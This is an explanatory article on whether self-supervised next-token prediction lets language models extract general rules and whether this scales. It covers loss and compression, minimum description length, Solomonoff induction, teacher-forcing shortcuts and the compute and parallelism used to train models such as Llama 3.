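# Can self-supervised learning on large datasets extract the rules of intelligence, and does it scale?

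## What does the claim say?

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Its makers train it on a huge body of text and code to predict what comes next. ChatGPT and its rivals are built on such models. In ordinary programming, a person writes the rules and the computer follows them. In machine learning, the computer starts from data instead, as the chapter *What is deep learning* in *Deep Learning with Python* explains. Nobody writes the rules of grammar or arithmetic into a language model. Some of the people who build these models believe that, with enough text and computing power, training a network only to predict makes it find the rules that produced the text, including the rules by which people reason.

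Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the boldest version of the claim. In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) wrote that humanity had discovered an algorithm that could learn "any distribution of data", and added in brackets that it really learned the underlying "rules". Learning the rules is a much stronger claim than learning a distribution, which is a full account of which data turn up and how often. A list of every sum printed in a schoolbook, with its frequency, describes a distribution, but someone who knows how to add can also do sums the book never printed. A rule here means a compact procedure that gives the right output for every case in its domain, including cases never seen, whereas a heuristic is a shortcut that works on familiar cases and fails on others. Altman also wrote that deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) "got predictably better with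 scale", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"*. The technology industry was less sure at the time. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) contrasted his confidence with systems that still made things up, behaved unpredictably and cost a great deal to run.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a more technical version in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026. He wrote that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from "training a compressor (or, equivalently, predictor)" on a very large corpus, although it looks like a collection of specialised techniques. In his simplified account, developers build a large computer, use it to train a predictor on unstructured data, and then use prompts, further training or rewards to bring out abilities that the predictor already has. His claim is about these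 abilities and leaves open what inside the network produces them. He calls the process less interpretable than ordinary software.

### How a model learns to predict

A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) described OpenAI's GPT-2, which had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. This vocabulary came from byte-pair encoding, which starts with the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur side by side, so a common word becomes one token and a rare word several.

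Given the tokens so far, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. This is next-token prediction. It is a form of self-supervised learning, in which the right answers are parts of the data itself: the next token is already on the page and nobody has to label it. Multiplying the predictions gives the probability of a whole text:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

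Developers score the predictions by the loss, also called log-perplexity: the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Take the sentence "The key opened the door." and suppose that a model gives its six tokens these (invented) probabilities:

| Token that came next | Probability | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|
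| The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| key | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| opened | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| door | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| . | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The right-hand column adds up to 14.51, and dividing by six gives a loss of 2.42. Perplexity is e raised to that power, about 11.2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were picking among eleven equally likely tokens. The word "key" accounts for over two fifths of the total, and even a better model could not eliminate that loss, because thousands of words can follow "The". There is more room for improvement on "door". A model that connects keys with doors might give it a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.40. That knowledge would reduce the total by 0.69, bringing the loss down to 2.30 and the perplexity to 10.

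Losses on different texts or with different vocabularies are not directly comparable, so OpenAI's figure for GPT-3.5, about 0.99 on the company's own code, cannot be judged against the 2.42 above. No one knows how low the loss can go. Pachocki does not expect it to reach zero, since that would mean the text was completely predictable.

Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. It begins with random values. For each batch of text the computer works out the loss and then how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. It moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

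θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, ∇L(θ) for the slopes of the loss, and η for the step size. This procedure, gradient descent, keeps any change that lowers the loss, whether it encodes a memorised phrase or a general rule.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Each token enters as a list of numbers and passes through a stack of layers. In every layer, an attention step gives each position a weighted mixture of information from itself and the positions before it, with weights that the network computes anew for each text. A second step then transforms the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Attention allows "key" to raise the probability of "door" three tokens later. The largest GPT-2 had 48 layers, 1,600 numbers per token and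 about 1.5 billion parameters, and it could take in 1,024 tokens at a time.

Pretraining is the first and largest self-supervised stage, and it produces a base model. A base model continues text, so it may respond to a question with another question instead of an answer. Post-training makes it more useful, through training on chosen examples or through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the method behind ChatGPT uses human judgments to train a reward function, which is then used to train the model on data that the AI itself produces. The claim about rules is mainly about pretraining, but most of the systems that people use have been through both stages. Pachocki concedes a related difficulty, which is that chain of thought (the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers)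 drastically improves abilities but doesn't improve the loss.

### From guessing letters to GPT-2

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, ran the task on people. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon asked a subject to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, counting spaces as letters. The subject got 89 of 129 right and made most mistakes at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations are possible. In a second experiment, the subject kept guessing until the letter was right, and got 79 of 102 on the first guess. From such counts Shannon estimated that English has an entropy, or unavoidable uncertainty, of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter for a reader who knows the preceding hundred letters, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. A reader who knows only the letter frequencies faces about 4 bits. Shannon also noticed that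 a record of the subject's mistakes could replace the text, because an identical twin who made the same guesses could use it to rebuild the passage. Pachocki's "compressor (or, equivalently, predictor)" goes back to this observation.

Shannon's subjects already knew English, so his experiments show that people who know a language predict it well. The modern claim is the converse, that good prediction implies knowledge, and it needs separate evidence.

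*Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) trained a very small network to predict each next word in 10,000 computer-generated sentences, each two or three words long, drawn from a vocabulary of 29 words. Elman coded every word as a string of bits with a single bit switched on, so nothing in the input made "cat" resemble "mouse". After six passes through the text, he compared the network's internal activity for the different words and found that it separated nouns from verbs. Within the nouns, it separated animate from inanimate things, and humans from animals. Elman then replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog". With no further training, "zog" took the place "man" had held in these groupings. He interpreted the results cautiously because the network had nothing to connect its categories with the world. His colleague Jay McClelland compared the task to learning a language by listening to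 the radio.

GPT-2 applied the idea to web text instead of toy sentences. Its training text, 40 gigabytes from pages that Reddit users had linked to, happened to include examples of tasks, such as a French phrase followed by its English translation. A model that can translate will predict the English better, and Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn to perform such tasks for that reason. They also argued that a labelled task written out as text is part of the sequence the model already has to predict, so a model that predicted the whole sequence perfectly would predict that part perfectly too. They acknowledged that whether training can get close to such a model is a practical question. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100, matching or beating three of four earlier systems without using any of CoQA's 127,000 or more training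 examples.

Sutskever, one of GPT-2's makers, later gave the idea its best-known wording. He told Patel that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to ...". He extended this to the people who write, saying that their thoughts, feelings and ideas could all be deduced from next-token prediction. He was more guarded that same month with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. According to the transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he said that the network learns a world model, "some representation of the process that produced the text". Researchers now use "world model" for an internal representation of the state of whatever produced the data and how that state changes. Having "some representation" requires much less than understanding the underlying reality, because a representation can be partial and wrong in places.

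### Four claims in one

People who discuss these remarks often run four claims together:

a. Networks that predict well recover the rules behind their data.

b. On human text, these include rules of human reasoning.

c. Improvement with scale is predictable.

d. Scaling can continue.

Claim (a) is too strong if Altman's "any distribution" is taken literally. A modern cipher can use a short fixed rule to generate an endless stream of digits, and if the cipher is secure, no predictor can find that rule with a practical amount of data and computing. The defensible version of (a) covers only some kinds of data and some kinds of network, and it is hard to determine which ones.

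Claim (b) can be false even if (a) is true. Text mostly records people's conclusions, and different procedures can lead to the same conclusion, so a network might reason soundly by steps that no person takes. Pachocki told *Nature*, as The Decoder reported, that what the models do is a form of reasoning but need not be the same as human reasoning. The stronger reading of (b), that the network reasons as people do, often relies on an analogy. For example, Stanford eCorner's recorded talk *Inside OpenAI* (2023) assumes that biological and artificial neurons may not be that different, and infers that a network that guesses the next word very well may resemble a person speaking.

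Whether (c) holds depends on what is supposed to be predictable. The loss might fall along a smooth curve while particular abilities appear unpredictably, and Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Altman's claim covers more than the loss, since he wrote that more computing and data make the algorithm better at helping people solve hard problems. A smooth curve would not establish (a) either, because a network that memorised more phrases every year would also improve steadily.

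The last claim, (d), concerns the supply of data, chips, electricity and money. Altman wrote that computing power must grow massively. Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that the data would run out at some point, and at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, according to the blog New Savanna, he said, "Pre-training as we know it will end." In a second interview with Patel, in November 2025, he said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Sutskever, one of the strongest advocates of (a), thus expects (d) to fail for pretraining in its present form, and he sees no contradiction in having held both views. Evidence against one of the four claims may not count against the others.

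### Four tests for a rule

Fitted curves and counts of available data can settle much of (c) and (d), but (a) and (b) require showing that a network has a rule at all. There are four ways to check this.

The simplest test is whether the network predicts unseen cases. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a network of Elman's type on strings from a small artificial grammar and found that it could become a perfect recogniser of that grammar. Real text has no such exact grammar to check against, and a good average score can mislead. Elman trained another network on a stream of bits in which every third bit followed from the two before it (1 if they differed, 0 if they matched) and the rest were random. Its error fell on every third bit, as if it had learned the whole pattern, but its individual outputs showed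 that it was applying the rule at every position, including those where the rule did not hold. The test cases must therefore be ones where the rule and the likely shortcuts give different predictions.

A researcher can also examine the network's internal activity. If the rule depends on some state, such as the position reached in a grammar or the pieces on a board, that state should be readable from the activity. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given fact from the activity. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues found information about the whole path through the grammar in their network. Such findings need controls. A colleague warned Elman that averaging the network's activity for each word over all its contexts could produce groups even if the network had learned nothing, because words of one category appear in similar contexts. Elman repeated the analysis on more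 than 27,000 separate occurrences, and none was grouped with another word's occurrences.

Even when researchers can read information clearly from a network's activity, the network may not use it. To test whether it does, they change the activity and observe the output. In a network trained on a grammar, they would edit the activity to encode a different position in the grammar, then check that the network predicts the symbols allowed from that position. Elman read word categories from his network's activity but did not edit the activity, so he did not test whether the network used those categories.

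Finally, what the network learned should carry over to new tasks and conditions. GPT-2's answers on CoQA are evidence that it can, but its results on LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, show that the transfer can be partial. GPT-2 got 52.66% right, and most of its errors were words that could have continued the sentence but not ended it. The model could continue a sentence well but had not picked up that this task called for an ending. When Radford and colleagues added a crude filter against words that could not end the sentence, the score rose to 63.24%.

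## Why might predicting the next token teach a model rules?

The main theoretical case for claim (a) starts from the link between prediction and compression. In Shannon's thought experiment, a person guesses a passage of text, and an identical twin can rebuild it from a record of the mistakes. Better guessers leave a shorter record. The better a model predicts its data, the smaller the file it can store them in. For long and regular data, the smallest file holds the rule that generates the data instead of the data themselves, so training a network to predict better should push it towards the rule. Mathematicians have proved that prediction and compression are equivalent, but nobody has proved that training leads a real network to the shortest description. Most of the dispute is about this step.

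### From predictions to a smaller file

Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, turns any predictor into a compressor. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and so on. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) encodes the letters "AIXI" this way: an "A" with probability 0.45 leaves the interval from 0 to 0.45, and the "I" narrows it to 0.09 to 0.36. The encoder then writes down, in binary, a number that identifies the final interval. The decoder runs the same predictor, makes the same divisions and recovers the tokens from the number.

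The width of the final interval is the product of all the predicted probabilities, and a wider interval takes fewer binary digits to specify. Encoding a text takes −log₂ p(text) bits, plus less than two more. The invented probabilities for "The key opened the door." multiply to one in two million, so the sentence takes 22 bits. The better model gives "door" a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.40 and needs 21 bits. Its total loss is lower by 0.69, which equals exactly one bit, because loss and file length are the same quantity in different units.

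There is a limit to how small the file can get. If the source gives each possible next token the probability p and the model gives it q, adding and subtracting log p splits the expected loss in two:

E[−log q] = E[−log p] + E[log(p/q)] = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the source, which no model can change. D(p‖q), the divergence between source and model, is never negative and is zero only when the two agree. Suppose "Yesterday, the weather was" is followed by "nice" three times in four and otherwise by "bad". The entropy is 0.81 bits. A model that gives each word a probability of one half has an expected loss of 1 bit, and the remaining 0.19 bits are the divergence. In running text, the expected loss at every position is likewise the sum of entropy and divergence, each averaged over the contexts that the source produces.

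Training can lower only the divergence, and a model that brought it to zero would predict exactly as the source does. But an enormous table with an entry for every context could do the same without any rule, so the argument that prediction teaches rules holds only if the predictor's size counts too.

Delétang and colleagues tested how well language models compress one-gigabyte files. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, compressed image patches to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG, and speech recordings to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. These figures exclude the size of the model, which the decoder also needs. Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but the compressed file and the parameters together took up fourteen times as much space as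 the original.

*Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) describes a scheme in which the compressed file contains only the training code and the encoded tokens, without the model's parameters. The decoder starts from the same untrained network as the encoder, decodes a batch of text, trains on it, and uses the updated network to decode the next batch. The file's length is the length of the code plus the sum of the losses during training, so a network that learns patterns from fewer examples produces a shorter file.

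### A list of sums, stored three ways

Take a file that lists all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, such as 37+58=95. The questions come in a fixed order, so only the answers need storing. Each fits in 8 bits, and a table of them takes 80,000 bits. A program that adds digit by digit and carries the one might take 200 characters, or 1,600 bits. A cruder program of 1,200 bits leaves out the carry and gives 85 for 37+58. It is right for 55% of the sums and exactly 10 too low for the others, and marking which answers to correct takes about 9,930 bits. (The two program lengths are illustrative.)

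| What the file holds | Bits for the method | Bits for corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of answers | 80,000 | 0 | 80,000 |
| Addition without the carry | 1,200 | 9,930 | 11,130 |
| Full addition | 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 |

The minimum description length principle is to choose the method H that minimizes L(H) − log₂ P(data | H), where L(H) is the length of the method in bits and the second term is the number of bits needed to encode the data once the method is known. Here, describing how to carry takes 400 bits and saves almost 10,000 bits of corrections. For numbers up to 999, the table would grow to 11 million bits, but a program that loops over the digits would stay the same length.

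The shortest option depends on the amount of data. If the file held only a random selection of the sums, the table would be shortest up to about 170 sums, the program without the carry from there to about 400, and the full addition program beyond that. So even a perfect compressor will memorise or use a heuristic until it has enough examples.

### The ideal predictor

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, took this preference for short programs to its limit. His predictor mixes the predictions of every possible program q, and gives a program of ℓ(q) bits the weight 2 to the power −ℓ(q):

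S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) q(x)

No single term can be larger than the whole sum, so for any program q:

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

If the program for addition is 1,600 bits long, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most 1,600 bits more, over any number of sums, than a predictor that could add from the start. Over a million sums, that is at most 0.0016 bits per sum. More generally, if any computable process generated the data, the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls such a predictor "universally reliable". Program lengths depend on the programming language, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that the method succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of language.

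The guarantee covers only predictions, so even this predictor need not identify the procedure that produced the data. Two programs that always predict the same thing both stay in the mixture forever. The predictor also can't be run on any computer. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) explains that the computer would have to determine which programs will eventually produce the observed text and which will run forever without producing it, and no general algorithm can do that.

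A transformer is much more limited. It does a fixed amount of computation for each token it reads, and gradient descent does not search through programs. The usual loss also does not penalize longer methods. Whether training produces a lookup table, a heuristic or a rule therefore depends on the network's inductive bias, meaning which solutions it tends to favor when several fit the data.

Theorists have proved some guarantees for transformers, but under strong assumptions. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) bounds the error of deep transformers on text from an artificial source, which combines a function common to all documents with one that varies from document to document. The paper treats this source as a starting point for analysis, not as a way to generate realistic text.

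### What a learner with limited computation can extract

A theory of what networks learn from data has to include the limit on computation. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, take all the programs that can make their predictions within a time T, and choose the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of the data X, and the second term is its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that a learner with this much computation can extract, and the entropy measures what still looks random to it. The digits from a secure pseudorandom generator have almost no epiplexity and nearly maximal entropy, even though a short program produces them all. This makes the exception for ciphers in claim (a) precise.

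Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours, so eight bits specify the rule. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models soon reached the lowest possible loss, and there was little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as computing power grew, and the models extracted a good deal of structure. All three rules are equally short, so we can't tell from a rule's length whether a network can find it.

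A network can also predict well under rule 54 without having found the rule. In another experiment, one model had to predict the final row directly, and its estimated program grew longer as it improved. Finzi and colleagues think it was learning about shapes that move across the row and what happens when they collide. A second model could work through the intermediate rows. It did worse at first, but beyond a certain amount of computing its estimated program suddenly became much shorter, probably because it had learned to apply the rule step by step. The second model fits claim (a) as Altman put it, while the first had learned real regularities other than the generating rule.

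Predicting data can also require inference that generating it did not. In an example that Sutskever gave in 2019, quoted by Finzi and colleagues, a model that predicts the murderer's name at the end of a mystery must have worked it out from the evidence. The novelist may have picked the murderer first and written the clues afterwards, without having to deduce anything. Finzi and colleagues tested a simple version of this by generating sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities and showing a network only part of the table. The generating program looked up each probability, but the network had to estimate the missing ones from the earlier symbols in the sequence. Its final loss matched that of an ideal predictor that did the same.

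A model with a lower loss has not necessarily learned more. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on chess games written as moves followed by the final board, and others on the same games with the board first. The board-first models had a higher loss, because recovering moves from a final position is harder, but they also had higher epiplexity, a measure of the amount of structure learned. After further training, they did as well as the other models on chess puzzles and were better at judging which side was ahead. Finzi and colleagues caution that the structure measured by epiplexity may be irrelevant to a given task.

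### Many tasks in one loss

Ordinary text differs from a list of sums in that one objective covers a great many tasks. The last word of each of these sentences depends on a different kind of knowledge:

- "In my free time, I like to run." Grammar rules out a noun such as "banana".
- "First grade arithmetic exam: 3 + 8 + 4 = 15." The last token is the result of a calculation.
- "Maya hid the present because she wanted it to be a surprise." A reader guesses the word from what Maya intends.

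The first two come from *Some intuitions about large language models* by Wei, who was a researcher at OpenAI. He describes the overall loss as a weighted average of the losses on all such tasks. A model with perfect grammar can improve only on other tasks, so he expects further reductions in loss to come from harder ones such as mathematics. The examples make it plausible that one objective rewards many skills, but any single completion could have a simpler explanation. "Surprise" often follows "wanted it to be a", so a network that had only counted phrases might predict the word correctly without representing Maya's wishes.

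One might still expect a next-token predictor to ignore everything that does not affect the very next token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain why it does not. They call a direction in the network's internal activity a feature, and trace three ways in which training can produce one:

a. Direct learning: the feature helps to predict the next token.

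b. Pre-caching: attention lets later positions read the feature, so errors on later tokens also adjust the parameters that compute it.

c. Circuit sharing: the network uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature that is useful in one place also appears in others.

The researchers trained a transformer on random games of the board game Othello. Some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next, but probes could still read their contents from the model, though less accurately than those of other squares. Pre-caching and circuit sharing had contributed to the model's representations of these squares, while direct learning had not detectably done so. In tiny models trained on children's stories, blocking pre-caching raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 but left most grammatical features intact. The signal from later tokens evidently helps prediction, though simple syntax can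 develop without it.

Rofin and colleagues, however, found that in Gemma 2, a Google language model, the features with the strongest signs of pre-caching contributed less than others to predicting tokens further ahead. They conclude that such look-ahead comes from overlap between the features that neighbouring predictions need, not from an implicit plan.

### Rare but decisive tokens

The average loss can barely change when a model corrects the errors that matter most. Suppose that a mystery of 100,000 tokens has ten suspects and names the murderer once. If a model solves the case instead of giving each suspect a probability of one tenth, its loss on that token falls by 2.30 nats, but its average loss falls by only 0.000023. Predicting commas better could easily lower the average more.

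The same problem affects rules. If someone adds two random ten-digit numbers, a carry that starts at the last digit will pass through all the others about once in two billion sums. A network that failed only on those sums would have an almost perfect loss on a random test, but it would not have learned the rule for addition.

Defenders of the compression argument can reply that training adds up savings over a whole corpus. Solving 100,000 such mysteries would save about 330,000 bits, enough to offset the length of quite a long procedure, and the divergence cannot reach zero while any token that the source produces gets the wrong probability. This reply works for skills that many texts require. It is much weaker for the longest carries, which hardly ever occur, and a real model stops well short of zero divergence. Researchers have to test the decisive cases separately, because failures on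 them will not show up in the average loss.

### Shortcuts from true prefixes

The chain rule of probability guarantees that any distribution of texts has a next-token predictor that fits it. Critics often answer that errors build up as a model writes. If each token has a 1% chance of error, a 200-token text contains at least one error more than 86% of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, consider both arguments incomplete. The chain rule shows only that a good predictor exists. The critics assume that training has produced a good predictor that makes errors while writing, and checking and backtracking might repair those errors. Bachmann and Nagarajan asked whether training could fail to produce a good predictor in the first place.

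During training, the model sees the true beginning of an answer and predicts the next token, a method known as teacher forcing. After training, it has to rely on its own earlier output. To expose this difference, the researchers designed a path-finding task on a star-shaped graph, in which several arms lead out from a central point. The model receives a shuffled list of the graph's connections, along with the centre and the end point of one arm, and must write out the path from the centre to that end point. An easy way to solve the task is to start at the end point, trace the single path back to the centre, and reverse it.

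They trained small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which is not a transformer, on 200,000 graphs until each model fitted the training answers perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path only about as often as random guessing would, which is one time in five for a graph with five arms.

The cause was that training showed the model the correct earlier steps. Once the model has seen the first one, it can find every later step by looking up the one connection that leads onward, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. Because of the cheat, the model can learn about the goal only from the first step. To get that step right, it must chain several operations correctly, and training gives no credit for a partly correct chain, so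 the model has little to learn from. When they supplied a random first step, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, except on graphs with many arms.

The average also hides this failure. With five arms of four points each, the model finds only 20% of the paths, but it would score about 80% on a test that had it predict one token at a time, always given the correct preceding tokens.

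Pre-caching, in which later tokens influence what the network computes earlier, doesn't solve this problem, because the later tokens are easy to predict without knowing the goal and so provide no useful training signal about it. Changing the order of the answer does. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models to write the path backwards from the goal, even those that started from random parameters learned the task. A chain of thought that traced the path back before giving the answer would supply the same missing steps.

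Another reply is multi-token prediction, which trains the model to predict several coming tokens at once, so that it cannot rely on the ones in between. Bachmann and Nagarajan tried a version that replaced the revealed answer with uninformative tokens, which forced the model to work out the whole path from the graph. In most settings, the models then could not fit even the training data. On some of the easier graphs, they learned the task and solved new cases too, and GPT-2 Large learned the points near the goal first, as it would if it were working backwards. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) accepts these successes as further evidence that teacher forcing causes the failure, but notes that the remedy did not work consistently. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same mechanism harms story-writing, where a writer may have to plan a backstory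 before writing a conflict that appears earlier in the story, but they did not test this.

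## How is the training spread over thousands of GPUs?

In Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task, the models could learn a shortcut because training always gave them the correct earlier steps. Supplying the correct earlier text also makes it feasible to train on trillions of tokens. Developers have the whole text in advance, so no prediction has to wait for the one before it, and they can compute all of them together. They do this on thousands of GPUs, which are chips that carry out many arithmetic operations at the same time.

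### All positions in one pass

A transformer that takes in a whole text at once could simply copy each next token instead of predicting it. The causal mask prevents this by setting the attention weight to zero wherever a position would draw on a later one. For the five tokens of "The key opened the door", the ticks mark the weights that remain:

| Position | The | key | opened | the | door | Token to predict |
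|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | ✓ | | | | | key |
| key | ✓ | ✓ | | | | opened |
| opened | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | the |
| the | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | door |
| door | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | . |

Each row is a prediction with its own loss, and one pass through the network makes all five. A recurrent network like Elman's has to go through the rows in order, because it carries its internal state from each word to the next. A text of 8,192 tokens takes it 8,192 steps, one after another. Meta's Llama 3 405B, a transformer with 405 billion parameters, has 126 layers to go through however long the text is. (Newer recurrent designs such as Mamba restrict how the state can change, so that they too can train in parallel.)

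Most of the arithmetic in a layer is multiplying each position's list of numbers by the same matrix of parameters. The computer can put the lists for all positions side by side and do one large multiplication. In Llama 3 405B, each list has 16,384 numbers, according to Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). One step in a layer multiplies a 53,248 × 16,384 matrix of parameters by a 16,384 × 8,192 matrix that holds one token's list in each column. That takes seven trillion multiplications, and none of the 436 million results depends on any other.

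Once the GPU has fetched a parameter from memory, it uses that parameter for all 8,192 tokens. This matters because GPUs calculate much faster than they move data. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate that Nvidia's H100 can do about 299 multiply-adds in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its memory. Square matrices have to be about 900 numbers on a side before multiplying them takes longer than moving the data to and from memory.

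A trained model loses this advantage when it generates text. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so every token takes another pass through all the layers. If an H100 generated a single text using a model with one byte per parameter, it would do only one multiplication for each byte it fetched and use about a third of one per cent of its computing capacity. Companies use more of that capacity by generating answers for many users at once. Even so, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek processed 4,026 tokens a second per GPU when reading prompts and 1,850 when generating text.

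### Six operations per parameter per token

A simple count gives the amount of arithmetic in a training run. One FLOP is a single operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. On the way forward through the network, the computer multiplies each parameter by one number per token and adds the product to a sum, which makes 2 FLOP. On the way back it has to work out two sets of slopes. If a layer computes Y = WX, where W holds the parameters and X the inputs, these are

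∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂Y)Xᵀ and ∂L/∂X = Wᵀ(∂L/∂Y)

Gradient descent needs the slopes for W to update the parameters, and the layer below needs the slopes for X to work out its own. Each is a matrix multiplication as large as the forward one, so the way back costs 4 FLOP. For N parameters and D tokens, the training compute C is therefore

C ≈ 6ND

The rule leaves out the compute used to compare positions in the attention steps. This compute grows with the length of the text, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph explain that it is usually small for most of training.

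Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens. The training compute was therefore about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Meta's reported figure. An H100 GPU has a peak speed of nearly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, and Meta's GPUs reached 38% to 43% of that. At 40%, one GPU would need about 3,000 years. If speed grew in exact proportion to the number of GPUs, 16,000 of them would need about 70 days. *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the length of the actual run as around two months.

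DeepSeek-V3 needed much less compute because it is a mixture of experts. Its layers contain many alternative subnetworks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that the model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Only the parameters in use count towards N, so the total is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's. The survey also reports 2.788 million GPU-hours, which may include later stages of training. That would take 57 days on the 2,048 GPUs described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

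### Dividing the work

Even with 3,000 years to spare, nobody could train Llama 3 405B on one GPU. At two bytes each, its parameters fill 810 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80. Training also needs memory for the gradients and for the optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters. Meta used AdamW, a refinement of gradient descent that keeps two running averages for every parameter. At four bytes each, these take up another 3.2 terabytes. Developers therefore have to divide the model as well as the text:

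| Method | What the GPUs divide up | What they exchange | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The texts in a batch | Gradients | Once per training step |
| Optimizer sharding | The optimizer's running averages | Summed gradients and new parameters | Once per training step |
| Tensor parallelism | Each matrix of parameters | Partial results | After every one or two multiplications |
| Pipeline parallelism | The layers | Each token's list of numbers | Between one group of layers and the next |
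| Expert parallelism | The experts in each layer | Each token's list of numbers | On the way to the experts and back |

Data parallelism works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. For most of the run, Meta used about 16.8 million tokens per step. With 16,384 GPUs, it divided these tokens among 128 copies of the model, each spread over 128 GPUs. Each copy computed the gradient for its own 131,072 tokens. Apart from rounding, the average of these gradients was the same as if one enormous GPU had processed all the tokens. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the copies had to combine their gradients every 6.2 seconds. Exchanges this infrequent can cross long distances. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between neighbouring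 buildings and that Nvidia tested the method on two data centres 1,000 km apart.

In plain data parallelism, every copy also stores the same running averages for the optimizer. With sharding, each GPU keeps only a slice of them. It receives the summed gradient for its slice, updates those parameters and sends the new values to the other copies. This adds no traffic, because ordinary gradient averaging also collects the sums and sends out the results. Meta sharded the gradients and the parameters too.

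Tensor parallelism requires the most frequent communication. If each output of a layer is a sum of 16,384 products, eight GPUs can add up 2,048 each, but they have to combine their partial sums before the next step can begin. Meta kept this exchange within a single server, where Nvidia's fast NVLink connects the eight GPUs.

In pipeline parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results on. Meta used 16 stages of eight layers, minus one layer at each end, where the GPUs had other work to do. If the whole batch went through in one piece, 15 of the 16 stages would always be idle. With p stages, and the batch cut into m pieces that follow one another, the idle fraction is

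(p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

With 16 stages, the GPUs are idle 48% of the time with 16 pieces and 19% with 64. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a schedule that can remove all of this idle time by computing the slopes for the parameters during the gaps, since no other stage needs them to continue.

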